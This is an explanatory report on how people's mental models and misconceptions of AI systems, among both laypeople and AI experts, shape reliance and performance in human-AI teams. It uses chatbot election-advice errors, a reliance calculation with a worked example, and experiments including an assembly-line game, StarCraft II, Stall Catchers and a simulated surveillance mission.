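# Misconceptions about AI among laypeople and AI experts, and their effect on human-AI teams

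## Human-AI teams, mental models and kinds of expertise

People who work with an AI system must repeatedly decide whether to accept its output. They base these decisions on their beliefs about how the system works, what it can do and when it goes wrong. Both laypeople and AI experts hold some false beliefs, which can lead them to accept a bad answer or discard a good one. Psychologists and computer scientists study this problem, often under the name of human-AI teaming.

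How people use a chatbot's answer can depend on where they believe it comes from. Someone asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, when the November 2026 US midterm election would take place in Michigan's 4th congressional district and how to vote in it. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones. If a voter who gets this answer believes that the chatbot copies its dates from an official list, she will write the date down and may miss the deadline. If she believes that it composes a likely-sounding answer that may be wrong, she will check the state's website first.

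Distrusting every answer would not help her either. In October tests for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 13.9% of seven major chatbots' answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Most answers were usable, but it is difficult to tell which ones.

### Teams and mental models

In the broad sense, a human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on one task whose result depends on both, so the voter and the chatbot form a team. Some researchers use stricter definitions, under which a voter with a single question probably wouldn't qualify. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) draws on a definition from research on human teams that requires common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) quotes a definition under which the members also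 adapt their roles as the work goes on and share their intentions with each other.

Still, the broad sense is close to what researchers mostly study in experiments. Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found that 34 paired one person with one AI. In 18 studies the person, like the voter, accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation and made the final decision. In other studies people play the cooking game *Overcooked* with an AI partner, or fly simulated reconnaissance missions with an AI as navigator. Hughes and Habli question, with good reason, whether findings from one type of team apply to another. A player who is wrong about what the AI cook will do next probably finds out within seconds, when it does something else, but the voter may not discover a mistake until after the deadline, if at all.

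Teams at work can also be larger. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data collection, an AI agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. How closely the statistician reads the code will depend on where she expects the agent to make mistakes.

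Her expectation is part of her mental model of the agent. A mental model is what a person believes about how a system works, what it can do and when it fails. The idea came from cognitive science, where Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality in the mind and Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into a theory in the early 1980s, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022). Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, soon adopted the idea. The late-1980s report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* defines a user's mental model as knowledge the user can "run" to try out an action mentally before choosing it. In the 1990s, researchers on human teams added the shared mental model. They reasoned that teammates who understand the task and each other's roles in similar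 ways can predict what the others will need. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly missions in a flight-combat simulation and found that pairs with more similar models went on to work together better and perform better.

Mathieu and colleagues measured how similar partners' mental models were, but similar models can both be wrong. When one partner is an AI, it matters more whether the person's model of the system is accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier studies in which more accurate perceptions of AI agents tended to go with better team performance. For decisions about reliance, the most important part of the model is whether the person trusts the AI to get each input right. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues (2019)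 reduce the mental model to this part.

A misconception is a belief about an AI system that is false of that system at that time. Many misconceptions are harmless. Andrews and colleagues repeat the design researcher Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to. These people misunderstand the machine but lose only a second. Conversely, someone may correctly describe how a language model works and still misjudge which questions it will get wrong. A test of what people know about the inner workings of AI therefore cannot replace a test of how well they work with it.

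Beliefs about AI also differ in generality. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that some researchers study what people believe about a particular system, while others study lay theories about AI as a class. The voter might believe that chatbots in general make things up and still trust the one on her phone. Researchers cannot observe either belief directly. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers construct their own model of a person's mental model from answers or behaviour, and that asking about a belief can change it. For example, asking how trustworthy an AI is may make the person more sceptical.

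### Laypeople, AI experts and task experts

Studies of human-AI teams often use the terms "expert" and "novice" without specifying whether they refer to knowledge of AI or knowledge of the work.

In this report, a layperson has no training or work experience in AI or machine learning, and an AI expert has at least one of these. A task expert is skilled at the work itself, such as a radiologist, a programmer or an election official, and may know a lot about AI or nothing. A radiologist who has never studied machine learning is both a task expert and a layperson, while a machine-learning engineer looking at an X-ray is an AI expert with no skill at the task.

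NPR interviewed Lisa Veldran for *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026). She worked for the city council of Madison, Wisconsin, for almost four decades, and used Google's chatbot Gemini to compare two candidates for governor. Her career would help her notice a dubious claim about Wisconsin politics, but it would not by itself teach her how a language model fills in a comparison table. Programmers are a harder case because their work seems close to AI. The report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* noted in the 1980s that a programmer may understand a piece of software very differently from someone who has never programmed, but writing software is not the same as training models. Tyler Black, a vice president at a software company who also spoke to NPR, knows that chatbots "hallucinate", meaning they produce false or invented answers,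 and checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience, told NPR that this is better than asking the same model twice, but that he had seen no evidence that it is effective.

A finding about one group cannot be assumed to hold for another, as the Michigan deadline illustrates. Suppose a language model gives the wrong date to a Michigan county clerk, a machine-learning engineer from another state and a first-time voter. The clerk rejects it because she knows the right date, whatever she believes about language models. The engineer knows that such a model can produce a wrong date in fluent prose, but she cannot tell that this one is wrong, and she may carry over assumptions from the systems she works on. The first-time voter has neither kind of knowledge. If researchers tested only clerks and found that they seldom accept wrong dates,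 they would have learned about the clerks' knowledge of election law. They could not conclude that clerks understand AI, much less that voters are safe from being misled.

The same goes for teaching. A lesson that chatbots can be wrong may help the voter a good deal, but it would tell the engineer nothing new. She may need to learn how this system differs from hers.

Groups of "experts" can also mix the two kinds of knowledge. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a January 2024 test in which about 50 people assessed how five AI models answered election questions. The organizers, who wrote the article, called the participants experts. The group included state and local election officials, researchers, journalists and technology veterans, and it rated half of the answers inaccurate. That judgment depends on knowledge of election rules, which gives an election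 official no particular authority on why the models went wrong or whether the next version will.

### Learned systems and the products around them

The oldest distinction in AI is between systems that follow rules people write and systems that learn their behaviour from data. A state could build a rule-based deadline tool by having an official enter the dates in a table and a programmer write instructions for picking the right row. If the official enters a wrong date, everyone who asks about that deadline gets the same wrong date until someone finds and corrects the entry.

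Developers of a learned system supply data and a goal instead of writing the rule themselves. A training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers, the parameters, until the system's outputs fit the data well. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the basic goal is to predict the next words of a text. The European Union's AI Act counts a system as AI only if it infers how to produce its outputs, which would leave out a plain lookup tool like the one for deadlines. Some systems that do not learn from data still qualify. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the law firm Reed Smith describes them as drawing inferences from encoded knowledge, using predefined rules, facts and logical reasoning.

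A trained language model contains no table with a row for Michigan, and its errors can be irregular in ways that surprise people used to ordinary software. In the 2024 test, Mixtral, a model from a French company, correctly stated that Californians cannot vote by text message. When the tester then asked how to vote by text in California, it answered "¡Hablo español!" People tend to compare language models to conventional software or to a human colleague. The preprint *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* argues that both comparisons misdescribe systems with such uneven abilities.

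The parameters change during training but, in most deployed models, stay fixed during use. If the Michigan voter tells Claude that its date is wrong, her correction becomes part of the text the model works from for the rest of that conversation. It doesn't change the parameters, so a neighbour who asks a minute later gets an answer from the same ones. Developers may later train a new version, sometimes on data that includes past conversations, and release it under a similar name. Some systems do update their own parameters during use, which is called online learning. The AI Act allows for such systems but doesn't require AI systems to adapt. Under its definition, which SCL quotes in *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

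People almost always use a model as part of a product, in which a company has added other parts such as standing instructions, filters and often a web search that fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. A memory feature saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones, so the product can seem to have learned from its user although the model's parameters have not changed. Tools let the model run programs or open files. Beliefs about these parts can also be wrong, and the mistakes can be harmful. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in a proposal for a workshop on mental models, describe a user who thinks that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's ".gitignore" list, which tells a version-control program what to leave out. The agent may be able to read them, and the user may end up sending sensitive data to an outside company.

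Testers and AI companies dispute how much the product built around a model changes its answers. The 2024 testers reached their five models through developer interfaces (APIs), which connect other software to a model and may lack some features of the public chatbot. One model, Meta's Llama 2, generated the claim that Californians could vote by text. According to the CBS News article *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that its public product, Meta AI, had answered most of the same prompts by directing users to election authorities. The testers reasonably countered that other public chatbots, including Perplexity Labs and Poe, ran on Llama 2. The dispute arose again in 2026, when Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing went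 through an API. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison with the web version had given similar results. A result for a model may not hold for a product built on it, so each case needs checking.

### Why a misconception has a date

A false belief about an AI system can become true when the model or product changes. In February 2024, Anthropic's head of trust and safety said in AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) that the company's model was "not trained frequently enough to provide real-time information about specific elections". Anyone who believed that month that Claude could report how a race stood on election night had a misconception. By October 2026, *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) listed web search among the ways Claude handles questions about live results. People who still believed that Claude could not report them,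 which had been correct in 2024, now had a misconception.

Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, had such a leftover belief about ChatGPT. When he used it to go through his ballot in September 2026, he mentioned that it had earlier refused to discuss politics with him. This time it offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. NPR gives no reason for the difference, and the cause may not have been a new model, since a company can change a product's instructions without changing the model. The belief did Johnson no harm because he brought up the refusal and immediately learned that ChatGPT would now help. A user who remembered the refusal and never asked again would have kept believing that ChatGPT wouldn't discuss politics.

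Differences between systems at one time matter as much as changes over time. In the October 2026 tests, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four, and ChatGPT on one in ten. The belief that a chatbot gets about a third of such questions wrong was accurate for Claude but far too pessimistic for ChatGPT. People can also be right about a feature and still draw a wrong conclusion from it. Claude could search the web by then, but less than four weeks after Prem and Kshirsagar's post, NPR reported that Claude had given wrong Michigan deadlines.

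Researchers who score people's beliefs as right or wrong therefore have to say which system and version they mean. A well-informed user of almost any major chatbot in 2026 would lose points for answering "it can look up today's news" on a questionnaire written for a chatbot without search.

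## How a wrong belief becomes a team error

A false belief about an AI system does harm only when it changes what someone does. In an advice task, where a person receives a recommendation and makes the final decision, the belief can change which recommendations the person accepts. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a short calculation to describe this choice.

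The person can either accept the AI's answer as it stands or ignore it and do the work herself. A correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. If she does the work herself, she is right with probability a, and she loses another λ points for time and effort either way. Bansal and colleagues assume that she takes the AI's displayed confidence as the probability that its answer is right. If b is instead her own estimate of that probability, the calculation also covers people with false beliefs about the AI.

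She expects accepting to earn

b − (1 − b)β

and doing the work herself to earn

a − (1 − a)β − λ.

Accepting is the better choice when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms gives b(1 + β) − β ≥ a(1 + β) − β − λ. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves

b ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose she is right 80% of the time, and she loses 0.3 points for doing the work herself and 1 point for a mistake. She should accept any AI answer she thinks is at least 65% likely to be right. If a mistake loses her 9 points, the threshold rises to 77%, because the effort she saves is now small compared with the penalty for an error. If doing the work loses her no points, she should accept whenever she thinks the AI is at least as accurate as she is.

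A misconception about the AI distorts only b, because β and λ depend on the task and a depends on her own skill. She may also misjudge her skill, but that isn't a misconception about the AI. A distorted b changes her choice only if it and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, if her threshold is 80% and she believes the AI is right 85% of the time, she makes the same choice as she would if she knew the true figure was 95%.

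When b is too high, she may over-rely on the AI, accepting its output where she would have done better without it. When b is too low, she may under-rely on it, rejecting or ignoring output that would have improved the result. Experiments provide evidence that beliefs about accuracy affect behaviour in this way. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both the accuracy they stated for a model and the accuracy that laypeople then saw it achieve. They counted how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. The stated accuracy affected trust, but the size of the effect could depend on the accuracy people then observed.

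### A worked example

A single figure for b is rarely enough, because most AI systems are better at some cases than at others. A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital model that errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knew this could follow the model for everyone else and make her own decisions for those two groups.

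Real error boundaries are usually blurrier, so this constructed example uses probabilities. The cases are split evenly between type A, on which the AI is right 95% of the time, and type B, on which it is right 55% of the time. The person can tell the types apart and is right on 80% of each. Doing the work herself carries no penalty (λ = 0), so she accepts the AI's answer whenever she believes the AI is at least 80% accurate.

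| What she believes about the AI | What she does | Type A correct | Type B correct | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% right on A, 55% on B (true) | Accepts A, rejects B | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 90% right on everything | Accepts everything | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| 55% right on A, 95% on B | Rejects A, accepts B | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Worse than she is on everything | Rejects everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |

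The AI alone gets 75% right, and the person alone gets 80%. With correct beliefs, the team gets 87.5%. Doing better together than either does alone is called complementarity. With any other belief in the table, the team loses this gain, and with two of them the person does worse than she would without the AI.

The belief that the AI is 90% right on everything ignores how its accuracy varies between types of case. This lowers the team's accuracy by 12.5 points, entirely because she over-relies on the AI for type B. Correcting the average would not fix this. If she learned the AI's true average, 75%, but still applied it to every case, she would reject all of the AI's answers and finish at 80%. She would be safer than before but would gain nothing from the AI.

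The person who has the AI's strengths reversed knows that its accuracy varies, and her estimates average out to the correct 75%. She already expects many mistakes but looks for them in the wrong cases, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not help her. She loses 7.5 points by under-relying on the AI for type A cases and 12.5 by over-relying on it for type B.

These verdicts assume that she loses nothing by doing the work herself. If she lost half a point for doing it and one point for a mistake, her threshold would fall to 55%, and no policy would beat accepting everything. Researchers who measure only accuracy can therefore mistake a sensible decision to save effort for over-reliance.

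### Learning where an AI fails

The table takes the person's beliefs as given. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues tested how well people can learn an error boundary from experience and how failing to learn it affects the team's score.

They used the assembly-line game they built for *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, decide whether objects are defective. An AI called Marvin makes a recommendation, and the worker either accepts it or presses a "compute" button that gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. In the reliance rule, this means a is 1, β is 4 and λ is 1, so accepting pays only when Marvin is at least 80% likely to be right. The software decides at random which objects are defective,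 so workers can't get better at the task itself and can score well only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

On average, workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as the rounds went on, but progress could be roundabout. Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to override it on those too, and then made another mistake on a red one before she realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came in about the first 45 rounds. For much of that time, her belief about Marvin was correct but too narrow.

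Teams do worse when the AI's error boundary is complicated. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on a single combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, since each new feature adds to the patterns a worker has to consider. But for a given number of features, scores rose when the failing combination was more specific, meaning that objects had to match more of those features.

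Random errors were even harder for workers. In three conditions, Marvin was always right outside the failing combination and wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in all three, although noisier failures made it harder for them to trust Marvin. In a fourth condition, where Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the combination and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to half.

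The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the combination, so accepting earned an average of only 1 cent there, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. Even a worker who had learned the pattern perfectly would have gained little by acting on it. The results as a whole may also be too optimistic. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, but some of those workers may have been trying honestly and failing to learn.

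A model's errors can look random when the user can't see what causes them. If a model fails on patients with a certain laboratory value and the doctor never sees that value, it can give a good recommendation for one patient and a bad one for another who looks identical to her. However closely she pays attention, she can't learn a clean boundary between the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A new version of the system can also move a boundary she has already learned.

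Bansal and colleagues conclude from these results that two AI systems with the same accuracy can produce different team results. They advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn. This advice is plausible but difficult to put into practice. In their 2020 paper, they trained classifiers to maximize a simulated team's expected score instead of accuracy. The expected score rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the score calculated from actual outcomes fell in 9 of them.

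### Working around known failures

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study for the explainable-AI program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Players with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the strategy game *StarCraft II* played a small custom scenario and chose in each wave of enemies whether to use an AI helper. Unlike the assembly-line workers, who could only accept or reject, the players could also change the situation so that the AI would succeed.

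The researchers had planted failures in the AI that made it perform badly in about a third of the waves. In certain situations it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. This happened, for example, when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

Players first played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its actions. Druce and colleagues found no evidence that the players' mental models or results improved significantly before the explanations, but both improved significantly afterwards. Players became better at choosing when to use the AI, and many also made situations safer for using it. For example, a player who knew about the bottom-left trigger could position her own units to draw enemies out of that quarter before using the AI.

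This is a second way a correct belief helps the team, and the reliance rule does not account for it. If the person in the worked example could turn half of her type B cases into type A cases, her team's accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 91.25% without any change in the AI or her skill.

However, wrong beliefs persisted. Some players saw a few failures, declared the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it, although it did well in about two thirds of the waves. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Players who dismissed the AI held too uniform a belief about it, like the person in the table who rejects everything.

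The study links beliefs to team results more closely than most because the researchers recorded both. It has weaknesses as evidence about explanations. Players received the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the improvement. An experimenter also led them through a tutorial in which they read explanations aloud. Several of the researchers who evaluated the explanation system worked for Charles River Analytics, the company that developed it.

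### When the person cannot solve what the AI gets wrong

In the assembly-line game, a worker who distrusted Marvin could press a button and get the right answer, but most people don't have that option. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that someone who knows exactly when an AI is unreliable still has to solve those cases herself.

Their experiment did not test that claim directly, but its results make it plausible. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. After a practice round, players labelled 40 clips alone. They then practised with a simulated AI and labelled another 40 clips with its recommendations on screen. The AI was right 75% of the time overall for every player,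 but its errors differed between groups. For one group, it was 75% accurate on both kinds of clip. For another, it was 95% accurate on flowing vessels and 55% on stalled ones, and for a third, it was 55% accurate on flowing vessels and 95% on stalled ones.

With the AI's help, players' average accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, still slightly below the AI alone. The average hides large differences in skill:

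| Players | Number | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Middle scorers | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| High scorers | 9 | 88% | 88% |

Working alone, the low scorers did about as well as they would have by guessing. They were similarly weak on both kinds of clip, so even the AI's 55% was slightly better than their own accuracy. If they had understood its errors perfectly, their best option would have been to accept every recommendation, which would have given them 75%. They fell short of that because they disagreed with more right recommendations than wrong ones. In every 100 clips, the AI was right on 75 and wrong on 25. Low scorers disagreed with 17 of the right recommendations and only 9 of the wrong ones, while high scorers disagreed with 7 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones.

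The middle scorers gained most when the AI was strong on stalled vessels, where they themselves were weak. The eight middle scorers in that group improved from 70% to 80% accuracy on average, and six ended up more accurate than the AI. Few players seem to have known why this AI suited them. In the two groups whose AI was better at one kind of clip than the other, 33 players answered a question about its errors. Nine correctly said which kind it got wrong more often, 21 thought it erred equally on both, and three picked the wrong kind.

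So a team can do well even when the person's stated belief about the error boundary is wrong. This is probably because players looked at the clip as well as the recommendation. They were good at recognizing flowing vessels, so they could often see when the AI wrongly called one stalled, even if they hadn't predicted the mistake. The reliance rule assumes that people decide whether to trust the AI before they work on the case, but many players did not. Eight people are too few to establish how much this matters.

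Players' beliefs about how the AI compared with themselves were associated with their results, as the rule predicts. Of the 30 players who improved and answered the survey, 16 rated the AI's performance above their own, compared with one of the 11 who got worse. Six players, all middle scorers, said they ignored the recommendations altogether, and four of them became less accurate.

### Results across many experiments

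Individual experiments can show that complementarity is possible. To find out how often it happens, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

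The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

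Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The number of chances to improve on the AI's answer probably matters too. When someone is much weaker than the AI, overriding it helps in only a few cases, so most of her overrides will be mistakes even if she chooses them with some care.

We don't know how much of the average loss comes from misconceptions. The meta-analysis compares performance and does not measure what participants believed. People can also follow bad advice because they are tired or hurried, and one participant in the Stall Catchers study admitted to following the AI "out of laziness."

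The experiments also gave people little chance to correct a wrong belief. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions where participants were told the correct answers. In those conditions the teams did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (g = 0.12), and in the rest slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally, so this is only a hint that feedback helps. It does fit the assembly-line game, where workers saw the outcome of each choice and most of them learned. The average loss in the meta-analysis comes from people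 with little experience of their AI partner, and teams with more experience may do better.

Better AI has not removed the loss so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier analysis using only studies of generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Still, the results agree with the earlier analysis, even though the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

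In the 2024 set, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few for a clear result. In the update, teams that divided the work did better than other teams when compared with either people alone or the stronger partner alone. This is a correlation, and studies with divided work may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, beliefs about the AI matter even more, because somebody has to decide which parts to hand over.

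### When partners have to coordinate

Suppose the person in the worked example divides the work in advance and never sees the AI's answers to its share. The team gets 87.5% right if she gives the AI type A and keeps type B, but 67.5% if she mistakes which type it is better at and does the reverse. These are the same figures as before, but the AI's mistakes are now harder to catch. A Stall Catchers player could look at a clip and notice that the recommendation was wrong, while someone who has handed over a whole category of work may not see the mistakes until much later.

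A wrong belief causes a further problem when both partners act at once. In an advice task, the person's own answer is as good as it would have been without the AI. In a coordination task, the value of her action depends on what her partner does. Suppose a kitchen has two jobs, chopping and serving, and the team scores only if the partners do different ones. If the person believes the AI will chop, she serves. If the AI also serves, the team scores nothing, even though each partner can do either job perfectly. By contrast, even the worst belief in the worked example left the team with two thirds of its answers right.

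The *StarCraft* players faced this problem whenever they switched the AI on, because they were also moving their own units. One player thought it would "go for the biggest guy" and described having to rescue it so that the player's own units weren't spread too thin. Druce and colleagues count this among the elaborate stories players told about simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy. A player who expects the AI to attack the biggest enemy when it is about to attack the nearest one will put her own marines in the wrong place.

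Adding AI agents to a team adds expectations that can conflict. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) studied teams of one person and two AI agents. When the agents' models of each other were incompatible, their joint work got worse. A person who understands each agent individually may still be unprepared for this.

Human partners also start with wrong assumptions about each other, but they usually notice and repair them by asking questions, confirming what they heard and correcting themselves. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews evidence that language models ask for clarification less often than people do, and that people are less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believe they are talking to an AI. In a single exchange, such as a request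 for a summary, the person can usually just ask again. But each step of a long joint project builds on the one before, so a wrong assumption that neither partner questions can spoil everything that follows.

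## An experiment in which laypeople and AI experts both misread a teammate

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) at the Georgia Institute of Technology had 60 people fly simulated surveillance missions alongside an aircraft controlled by an AI agent, with both partners acting at once. They mainly wanted to compare ways of teaching people about the agent before the mission (familiarization). They also expected participants with AI experience to understand the agent better. Among participants who received familiarization, those with AI experience understood the agent less well than the laypeople, who also had misconceptions.

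### The mission and the agent

The participant sees a map with two aircraft and several targets, shown as dots. She steers one aircraft by clicking on the map, and the agent flies the other. They have four minutes to classify targets as hostile or not and to identify the weapons of the hostile ones. An aircraft can classify a target from a safe distance, but to identify a weapon it has to fly within the weapon's range, where it may take damage. Each aircraft starts with 10 health points. The agent's aircraft withstands weapons better than the participant's, so it makes sense for her to classify targets and send the agent to identify weapons. A participant who doesn't know about this difference has little reason to divide the work that way.

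The agent follows rules that the researchers wrote. It flies to the nearest target that fits its current priorities, which specify whether to look for weapons as well as targets and whether to favour one quarter of the map. The participant can switch between three control modes at any time. In Priorities mode, she sets the priorities and the agent plans its own route. In Override mode, she tells it to fly to a particular point or to stay where it is. In Auto mode, the agent sets its own priorities. Its remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby determine whether it goes after weapons. It favours the quarter with the most unknown targets, but only if that quarter has at least seven more than any other.

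### Three groups and a short quiz

The participants were students and faculty from a local university, aged 18 to 39, and all had some experience with video games. Bowers and colleagues divided them into three groups of 20, using a questionnaire to balance the groups for AI experience, gaming experience and trust in automation.

The first group read a six-page document about the agent's route planning, decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. It was based on the "model cards" that developers commonly use to describe machine-learning models. The second group flew a no-stakes practice round with the agent. The control group learned only that the agent would help search for targets and how to command it. The document and control groups flew their practice round without the agent.

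Everyone then flew four four-minute rounds with the agent, on the same four maps. Afterwards they took a quiz with three questions about what the agent would do:

- Would it fly to a single nearby target or to a distant cluster?
- On its way to a quarter of the map that the participant had chosen, would it make a detour to identify targets near its route?
- Would it favour a quarter with six more targets than the others?

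Under its rules, the agent would fly to the nearby target and would not favour the quarter with six more targets, because the threshold is seven.

| Group | Target or cluster | Detour | Six more targets | Average score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% right | 75% right | 30% right | 1.50 |
| Document | 60% right | 80% right | 45% right | 1.85 |
| Practice with the agent | 47% right | 89% right | 47% right | 1.84 |

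The groups given either form of familiarization scored slightly higher, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.37). No group did very well. The first question had two answers to choose from, and the other two appear to be yes-or-no questions, so guessing on all three would give an average score of 1.5.

### What changed with AI experience

The results look different when participants with AI experience are separated from those without:

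| | With AI experience | Without AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| Document or practice with the agent | 1.45 | 2.11 |
| Control | 1.69 | 1.14 |

Laypeople who received familiarization scored almost a full question higher on the quiz than laypeople in the control group, but AI experts who received it scored slightly lower than those in the control group. Nobody took the quiz twice, so these comparisons between different people don't show that familiarization made any expert's understanding worse.

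Bowers and colleagues suggest that the experts had preconceptions about how rule-based agents behave, which did not always fit this one. The experts would then have applied beliefs formed on one system to another without checking them. The paper gives no example, but the first quiz question suggests one. Someone who has trained agents to maximize a score might expect this agent to head for the cluster, where there are more points to collect. That would be a reasonable guess about many agents, but this one goes to the nearest target.

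Laypeople made a different kind of mistake. Some assumed, for instance, that all machine-learning systems keep learning while people use them. Most deployed systems don't, and this agent didn't learn at all. A participant who thought it was learning might repeat a command, hoping the agent would learn her preference by the last round. Bowers and colleagues do not report that anyone did this, or how many people held the belief.

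The researchers heard laypeople state their misconceptions but inferred the experts' from low quiz scores. No quiz question covered whether the agent learned, so a layperson could believe that it did and still get full marks. The experiment therefore can't establish which group understood the agent better overall.

### Did carried-over beliefs cause the low scores?

The explanation is plausible, but Bowers and colleagues did not measure what the experts believed before they met the agent. If the explanation is right, experts in the control group should have been the most misled, because they had the least information to correct their preconceptions. But they outscored the laypeople. Perhaps the document's technical terms reminded experts of systems they knew, or perhaps experts paid less attention to the familiarization because they thought they already understood the agent. Either could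 be consistent with some version of the explanation, but the second would make overconfidence part of the cause.

These results could also be due to chance. The paper does not report how many experts were in each group, but the control group's averages are possible only if 13 people had AI experience and 7 did not. Those 7 laypeople gave 8 correct answers in total, and 4 more would have closed the gap with the experts. The reported p-value for that gap is 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Bowers and colleagues give no p-value for the reverse gap among those who received familiarization, and they describe the trend as weak. The percentages imply that 39 people in the two familiarization groups took the quiz, but no split of those 39 into experts and laypeople produces both reported averages and the right total of correct answers, so some participants may be missing from the comparison.

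A three-question quiz is also a crude test. The question about six extra targets is especially awkward because an expert who knew that the agent favours crowded quarters but forgot the exact threshold would get it wrong, while someone who thought crowding made no difference would get it right. Most participants found the formulas behind Auto mode too complex to use during play, and fewer than half of the document group answered this question correctly.

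"AI experience" probably covered a wide range. About two thirds of the control group had some, which suggests that the threshold was low. A student who had taken a machine-learning course may have counted alongside someone who builds machine-learning systems for a living. The laypeople were unusual too, since 55 of the 60 participants had at some point spent more than five hours a week on video games. People with less gaming experience might have found it harder to learn about the agent by watching it.

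### How familiarization changed the way people played

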